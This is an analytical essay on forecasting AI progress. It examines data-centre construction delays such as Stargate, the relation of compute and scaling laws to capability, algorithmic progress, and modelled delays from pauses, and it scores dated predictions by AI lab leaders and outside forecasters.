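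Power supply problems could stop the New Mexico site altogether. The developers plan to run it on up to 2.45 GW of natural-gas fuel cells, and Cleanview found no public plan to connect it to the grid. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked the pipeline that would have delivered the gas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects completion at the end of 2028, which is the date in a stormwater permit plus a year added as a precaution. Its June satellite images showed structural work under way on the main buildings, but images can't show whether the pipeline will get its permit. This is the largest of the seven sites, and I would give it less than an even chance of running at full power by the end of 2028.

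OpenAI's executives have continued to present the programme as a success. In a 2026 memo, chief operating officer Denise Dresser told staff that securing compute early had given the company "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. But Anthropic had a gigawatt site first. Cleanview's satellite analysis shows that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, using ordinary grid power. Cleanview was promoting its own report on data centres that generate their own power, but Epoch AI's dates for the two sites support the comparison. However, Epoch AI also judged in April that the full $500 billion project was "more than pure ambition" and still had time to finish by 2029.

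### The wider record

Stargate's delays are typical. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* named five American sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power during 2026, and Epoch AI's later data show how those sites progressed.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | January | March |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2, Memphis | February | Between April and mid-June |
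| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | March (borderline) | Last two buildings running in June; probably still below 1 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus, Ohio | May | Probably still below 1 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July | Early November (estimated) |

None of the five arrived on time, even though the forecasters had satellite images and permits and were looking less than a year ahead. The Meta forecast missed partly because the count changed. Epoch AI removed six buildings from the site's total in April, according to its *Changelog*, after an industry expert said they didn't hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed.

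The same forecasters also predicted that the most powerful site of 2026, Colossus 2, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This was slightly too low, as the site had 1.475 million by late November, according to Epoch AI, although their forecast for a single month was wrong at every site. The largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000.

The total capacity of the tracked sites has grown faster than any single site's schedule would suggest. In Globaia's copy of the data, their IT power rose from 3.0 GW in January 2025 to 7.5 GW a year later and 13.3 GW in September 2026, while their compute rose from 2.3 million to 13.9 million H100-equivalents. These totals are interpolated linearly between dated observations, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute (range 30% to 79%). But a sixfold rise in compute in 20 months is far too large for those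 weaknesses to explain.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also spent more than planned in 2025. Their capital spending was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), which is 26% above the roughly $325 billion in press tallies of their plans early that year. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, using the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

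The comparison for 2025 is not exact. Microsoft's early figure of $80 billion was for AI data centres in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, whereas the $410 billion is for all capital spending, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. These differences could explain some of the 26%, but probably not most of it, because all four companies raised their plans during the year. The totals also leave out OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about whether Stargate's own money is arriving.

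### How sites can slip while the total beats the forecast

This is partly because companies start more projects than forecasters expect. Suppose a forecaster expects ten 1 GW sites to open in a year. If companies start fifteen and four slip into the following year, more than a quarter of the projects are late, but 11 GW still opens. Sites delayed from the year before add to that total.

Fast growth also hides delays. The IT power of the tracked sites has been doubling about every nine months, so if every site opened three months late, the total at any moment would be about 20% lower than planned. If the companies' plans were also 25% larger than a forecaster had assumed, the total would match the forecast even though every site was late.

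Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, and a company whose building is late can often install its chips in another one. The land and power can also pass from one company to another, as Abilene's expansion shows. The failure of one site therefore matters less to the total capacity built than to Stargate's sponsors.

Spending figures can overstate progress, however. They include money spent on unfinished buildings that aren't running any chips yet, and generating power on site can raise the cost per gigawatt. A forecaster interested in compute should rely on the number of running chips and use spending mainly as an early sign of what will open in a year or two.

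This works only while delays at different sites have different causes. A shortage of turbines or a change in the law could hold up many sites at once, and the extra projects would then be late as well. The American midterm elections of November 2026 made such a shared delay more likely. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won, and OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027. Within days, the company made promises on energy, water and infrastructure costs. Combs (2026) presented these promises as a change in how it builds in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, and Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that it had also proposed policies.

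New restrictions would probably have little effect on the 2027 total, because most sites due that year are already under construction. A large site takes two years or more to build, so the restrictions would mainly reduce capacity opening in 2029 and later. The exceptions are sites that still need a permit for their power supply, such as the one in New Mexico.

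## How much AI progress follows from compute

Working data centres already hold millions of AI chips, and the total has grown faster than forecasters expected. The fourth of the five steps leads from those chips to a technical milestone, here a model that can do something earlier models couldn't. For a given training method, the compute used largely determines how accurately a model predicts text, so developers can forecast that accuracy well. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder.

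### Compute and prediction error

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a huge collection of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program keeps adjusting the model so that it gives the true continuation a higher probability. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

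The pretraining loss measures the error left after the first stage of training. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 8, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

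A scaling law is a regular relation between training compute, C, and the loss. One common form is:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can fully predict what people will write. The figures below are illustrative and assume a floor of 1.70 and b = 0.15.

| Training compute (operations) | Distance above the floor | Loss | Perplexity |
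| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 0.40 | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.28 | 1.98 | 7.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 6.3 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the distance above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so halving that distance takes about 100 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically increased its training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

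Developers can fit the loss curve on small runs and extend it to a large one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company that knows its chips and its training method is in much the same position as the genome laboratories of 1998, which knew how many reads they needed and what each one cost. But the curve describes one training method on one kind of data. Better methods or better data shift the whole curve, and this shift is called algorithmic progress.

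### Why a lower error is not an ability

A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with the ability a forecaster cares about. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though it would predict ordinary English very badly.

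Long tasks further complicate the relation between compute and progress. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 8% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%. A forecaster who counted only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, even though the error rate per step had fallen smoothly.

RL breaks the link between pretraining loss and ability most visibly, because it can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many test results into one score.

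| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of text, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained heavily with RL to reason through problems, scored higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

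These scores are approximate. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that the models took the capability tests under different settings. The index is Anthropic's adaptation of a public one from Epoch AI. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on a personal website, most of the tests in Anthropic's version are private, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. But the two indexes nearly agree for these models. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.67 and o3 a score of 147.06. It also reports that the best score rose at a rate of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

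Loss and ability have recently diverged in the other direction too, with loss falling much faster and measured ability not speeding up to match. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures back to GPT-3.5. Radar Digital reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Researchers don't agree on why ability hasn't kept pace. The newest models may not yet have had all the RL they will get, or a further fall in loss may now bring less ability than it used to.

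### Which chips train the model

A forecaster using a scaling law needs to know the training compute, and a company's total compute is a poor guide to it. Companies divide their chips between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training runs for released models, but also trial runs, generating artificial training data and basic research.

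Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference. Final runs therefore made up about 7% of its total compute spending, inference about a quarter, and experiments and other research about two-thirds. Two Chinese developers spent a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. This may be because companies that follow the leaders have less to discover themselves.

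Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI treats the other 60%, the cost of providing the service, as entirely compute.

The split may have changed since then, because spending has grown so quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, one of three measurements meant to help the public track AI development. Regular disclosures like this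 from every lab would replace a lot of guesswork.

You can't tell from a site's capacity in gigawatts what the site will be used for. If a 1 GW site divided its power in the proportions OpenAI used in 2024, it would on average devote about 70 MW to final training runs and about 260 MW to answering users, and the owner could change that split within days. Most of the world's capacity also doesn't belong to the companies that build the strongest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

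### Better methods

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor, and published estimates of that factor vary widely. If the factor is three, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for the compute needed to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024): pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 7.6 months |
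| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 | 4.6 months |
| MIRI: catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind Epoch AI's capability index. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and fits a line through those models over time. This method counts RL and other later training as well as pretraining. The resulting trend also measures how fast others can catch up with the leaders, which is easier than getting there first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that all gave a halving time of six to eight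 months. It argues that two of them concern the cost of training and the third the cost of running a model, and that they have quite different explanations.

Kaplan's article adds evidence that outsiders didn't have. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, and that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has since clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

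A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for today's data centres. The eight buildings at Abilene hold about 403,000 chips, which together can do about 2 × 10²¹ simple operations a second. If they sustained a fifth of that rate in training, they would finish the run in about three days, and 7% of them would finish it in about six weeks. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A forecaster who assumed that training runs had grown as fast as the largest sites would have credited chips with gains that came from better methods.

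Researchers estimate algorithmic progress using outside figures for training compute, so the errors Kaplan describes affect those estimates too. If the compute figures were too high by the same factor every year, the estimated rate of progress would be right, but if the overestimates grew over time, the true rate was faster than published. Anthropic knows its own compute, so Kaplan's claim about the amount deserves a lot of weight. Kaplan's claim about what drove the gains is an interpretation that readers can't check without the company's data.

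### Do better methods need more chips?

Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Most R&D compute goes to these tests, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If both points are right, the chips matter a great deal even though the final training runs are modest.

Some methods also bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A design that splits a model into specialised parts might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but be equivalent to having four times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory with few chips could test such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it.

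A small-scale experiment is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of the publicly known training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They judged the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, well below the published estimates. The runs were ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations, so methods that help only at large scale would barely show up. The experiment also left out the laboratories' private methods and data, and all RL.

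AI systems now do part of the research, which makes the contributions of chips and researchers harder to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

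Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. His calculation uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

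Labour here includes work by AI. Under this formula, a company that kept its compute fixed would need about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)) to double its rate of progress. If it doubled its compute as well, it would need twice the labour, and the extra compute would account for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half.

The conclusion depends on how much Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Anthropic's spending grew fourfold per year, which makes his estimate plausible, but that total also includes the cost of running its models. METR had better data, including training compute in each area of research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. People outside the company therefore can't be sure of the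 relative importance of chips and researchers.

### What happens when the input changes

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, it would have used about 100 times as much as it had for GPT-4. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who went by training compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, because companies had kept building data centres and had more and more spare computing capacity relative to the size of their training runs.

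On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller research continued. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, added the delay to its model of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the model estimated dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

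A rough check gives a similar answer. If final runs use about 10% of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, pausing them for 42 days loses about four days' worth of R&D compute. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company can use the idle chips for experiments.

The same group's model gives much longer delays for measures that slow the research itself. Amodei also proposed making companies wait before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the AI Futures Project's model, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the compute that companies may spend on making models more capable.

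| Change | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
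| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A waiting period slows it more than a late start does because the wait applies to every model, although research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The cap slows it the most because it takes away the chips that researchers use for experiments.

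These delays are outputs of a model, and no one has yet observed any of them. The estimates are also closely related, since two of the three sources belong to the AI Futures Project and the third used its model. Lifland and colleagues favour pausing AI research as soon as possible, so the finding that milder measures achieve little supports the policy they already preferred.

Slower compute growth delays progress more if better methods also depend on compute. Suppose a company expects its training compute to grow fourfold a year and its methods to improve sixfold, for a combined factor of 24 a year, and expects to reach some milestone in three years. If compute grows only twofold a year but methods still improve sixfold, the combined factor falls to 12 and the milestone takes 3.8 years. But if the sixfold rate depended on the planned growth in compute, in line with Greenblatt's exponent of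 0.45, methods would improve at 73% of the planned pace after one year and 54% after two, and the milestone would take about six and a half years. The calculation assumes that research labour grows as planned, so a company whose AI systems took over more of the research than planned would reach the milestone sooner.

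## Dated promises by AI laboratories and how they turned out

Forecasters can tell little from compute about when AI will be able to do a particular job, so many people rely on the dates that laboratory leaders announce. OpenAI set two of the clearest. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the post, in which Altman added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman had called both dates "plausible" in a livestream. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal.

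### The research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person a few days.

The September definition of OpenAI's AI research intern was probably an easier goal than the original one. According to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the intern should handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. By March 2026 he was describing something narrower. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) quotes him on a system that people could give tasks "that would take a person a few days". The September definition kept the task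 length of a few days but left out proposing experiments. In OpenAI's favour, Pachocki gave the narrower version six months before the deadline, when the company couldn't yet be sure of the result.

The system also had a head start. In October 2025, in the thread that Kellogg copied, a developer posting as xjdr wrote that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already ran most of their experiments. The developer showed it managing 16 at once.

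### What OpenAI measured

In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the figure that attracted most attention. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours that people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the count adds up the hours of agents working at the same time, including those that other agents launched. It therefore measures running time, and a researcher who starts ten agents on one problem and discards nine of the answers gets the same score as one who uses all ten. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output" per human day.

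The change in how researchers work is real, though. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked.

There is less evidence on quality. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI wrote that the need for human steering grows as tasks become more complex.

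At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, research lead Tejal Patwardhan gave a more favourable figure, saying that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Both figures can be true only if agents succeed in more than two-thirds of attempts, because fewer than half of the successes are unaided and unaided successes make up more than a third of all attempts. That success rate would be impressive for day-long tasks, but the two figures may cover different months or different tasks.

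Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be credited entirely to agents. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. It has good evidence that agents do a lot of its research work, but much weaker evidence of how much they have sped it up.

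### Grading one's own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured it and then graded itself, and that nobody outside the company can check the work.

An earlier result shows the value of an outside test. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It had recruited three former medallists to mark the answers. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, with marks from the competition's official coordinators. Although OpenAI had arranged its own grading here too, it hadn't written the problems and anyone could read the proofs, whereas the research tasks of September 2026 were private.

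A forecaster can still learn something from a self-graded milestone. Suppose OpenAI would have announced success with a probability of 0.95 if its system met Pachocki's October description, and 0.6 if the system met only the easier definition. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so the announcement would raise a forecaster's probability that the October version exists from 50% to 61%. The evidence that the system met the easier definition is much better, because OpenAI published figures that count against its own claim, such as the intervention rate. The fairest assessment is that OpenAI met its deadline, but for a goal that had become easier.

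### What would count in March 2028

The wording of the second goal has also varied. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported the October 2025 version as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki describes a tool that forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes up the results with limited supervision. Altman left room for adjustment, saying in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* that the goal is to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

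By June 2026 OpenAI was describing the goal in milder terms. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's own staff. If a third of day-long tasks counts as a significant fraction, OpenAI was already close to meeting this version in September 2026, 18 months early. Claiming success on that basis would be another goal substitution.

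A fair test would hold OpenAI to the October 2025 description. The system would have to choose a worthwhile question, plan and run several weeks of experiments, and write up a result other researchers could use, while people checked only the finished work. OpenAI already tracks two measures that would help, which are how often people intervene and how much of the agents' output is high-level planning. If planning is still a minimal share in 2028, the system will be a faster assistant that falls short of the description. Outside researchers would also need to see a sample of projects that OpenAI hadn't picked for their success.

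In March 2026 Pachocki still wouldn't let AI "design the whole thing", The Decoder reported, though it now finished experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding. Progress since then has been fast. A reasonable forecast might give OpenAI an 80% chance of announcing success by the end of March 2028, and a little better than even odds of passing the stricter test.

### Nine other claims

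The next table includes only public claims made in 2023 or later by heads of companies that train their own large AI models. Each names something AI would do by a set date, no later than the end of 2026, although one has a second part that runs to 2028. The speakers are Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs both xAI and the carmaker Tesla.

| Claim | Due | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
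| Amodei, August 2023: in two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | August 2025 to August 2026 | On time |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too vague |
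| Musk, January 2025: paid rides in Teslas that drive without supervision in Austin | June 2025 | Late by about seven months |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Late by up to four months at Anthropic; missed for all code |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | On time at Anthropic; unproven for all code |
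| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive | End of 2026 | On time |
| Musk, by September 2025: AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
| Altman, October 2025: small new discoveries by 2026, perhaps big ones by 2028 | End of 2026 and 2028 | On time, and early for big ones in mathematics |

This record is much better than that of the simulated human brain. Of the seven claims that were both due and clear enough to score, four came true on time on a generous reading, two came true months late and one failed. But nine famous claims by three people are a poor sample, because journalists and critics remember the boldest. A list of only misses is just as misleading. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 statements going back to 1950, and a forecaster who calculated a success rate from it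 would get zero.

Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was more confident about AI writing 90% of code than about it writing essentially all code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes him as saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about the 90%, but only that "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code in twelve months. People often drop the "may" when they repeat the second prediction. Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant.

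Seven months later Amodei said the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, though the share was probably nearer 90% counting throwaway scripts. The share across the whole industry was lower still. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of production code. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but it is hard to believe the industry figure was near 90%.

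Anthropic reached that level a little later. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool, said that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the rest of the company's (Fortune, 2026). Redwood Research had read Amodei's range as a median of about 4.5 months and expected the wait to be 9 to 15 months. Cherny spoke after ten and a half months, so Amodei's forecast was wrong by a factor of about two, though only a few months late. Daring Fireball had marked the forecast's anniversary in March 2026 expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by then, and that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written.

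For that reason, the 90% figure is also a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who reached 90% would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

Amodei's own assessment is more forgiving. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A two-year margin is so wide that a forecast for next year can hardly fail.

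Musk's record is worse, particularly on self-driving cars. Keenable lists a coast-to-coast autonomous drive promised for 2017 and a million robotaxis promised for 2020, neither of which happened. Tesla opened a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering rides without one in January 2026. On general intelligence, Musk forecast in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. In 2024 he expected AI to pass the smartest human in 2025 or soon after, and by September 2025 he had moved the date to 2026, according to Fortune (2025). If the claim covers all kinds of thinking, OpenAI's agents are evidence against it because they still needed help with half a day's work, although machines already beat the best people at some kinds of mathematics.

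Altman's claim about agents is the hardest to score because it was worded with "may" and "first", so almost nothing could have proved it wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) nevertheless quotes it among the year's boldest predictions. Altman's forecasts of discoveries were easier to check. According to Patwardhan, OpenAI's models have helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which settles the forecast about new insights.

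### Outside forecasters were often slower

People with no company to promote have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on long-term risks that included some questions due by 2025. The 169 participants included experts on each subject and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

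Superforecasters and subject experts forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. That year the institute scored four AI questions, the Olympiad question and three on standard tests of language models. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

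Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and the better general forecasters predicted the slower progress of the two. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which probably made their forecasts worse. In 2022, AI systems had so far been bad at hard mathematics, and ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of that year.

The tests have become obsolete just as fast. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last of the problems no AI had solved before, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". The revision makes the two scores slightly hard to compare, but it can't account for most of the rise. A forecaster who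 had assumed even a five-point gain each month would have expected about 75%.

Outsiders have not all been slow, and one publishes a full record of its forecasts. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten forecasts for the next year, which it later grades in public. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were fully right. Because its forecasters write down every forecast beforehand and count the failures, the 48% is a success rate, which can't be calculated from the laboratory leaders' claims. It doesn't show whether the forecasters are well calibrated, since they attach no probabilities. A 48% record would be excellent if each forecast had a one-in-four chance of coming true, but poor if each was nearly certain.

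Long-range forecasters are even harder to judge. Pachocki credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with foreseeing the present moment. But in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls scoring Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022 and finding both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. Kurzweil may have been right about the large trend but wrong about most details, in which case a reader who knows only his famous success would trust the details too much.

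On this evidence, laboratory leaders have been better than outsiders at predicting what models will do with text, code and mathematics in the next year or two. Their predictions about self-driving cars and about AI surpassing people at everything have been worse.

### Reasons to shade a date

Announcing an early date helps to raise money. In the week OpenAI set its two research goals, it also presented plans for about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure and a new corporate structure that ties its fundraising to a public-interest mandate. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report, Altman and Pachocki published their June 2026 plan on the day OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. At the Council on Foreign Relations event where he made the code forecast, Amodei conceded that he might be "high on my own supply". He also named a loss of investor confidence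 as one of the three things most likely to stop AI progress, and said disbelief could become self-fulfilling by cutting off capital. If so, a confident forecast from someone in his position is partly a way to keep investors' money coming in.

Companies also have a reason to set cautious goals, because missing one publicly is embarrassing. A company that knows what its unreleased models can do can choose a goal it expects to reach and let the public treat success as a surprise. This may partly explain why OpenAI met the research-intern goal. The forecast still had some value because it drew on real inside knowledge, but meeting the 2026 date is only modest evidence about the 2028 goal, which depends on research the company hasn't done yet.

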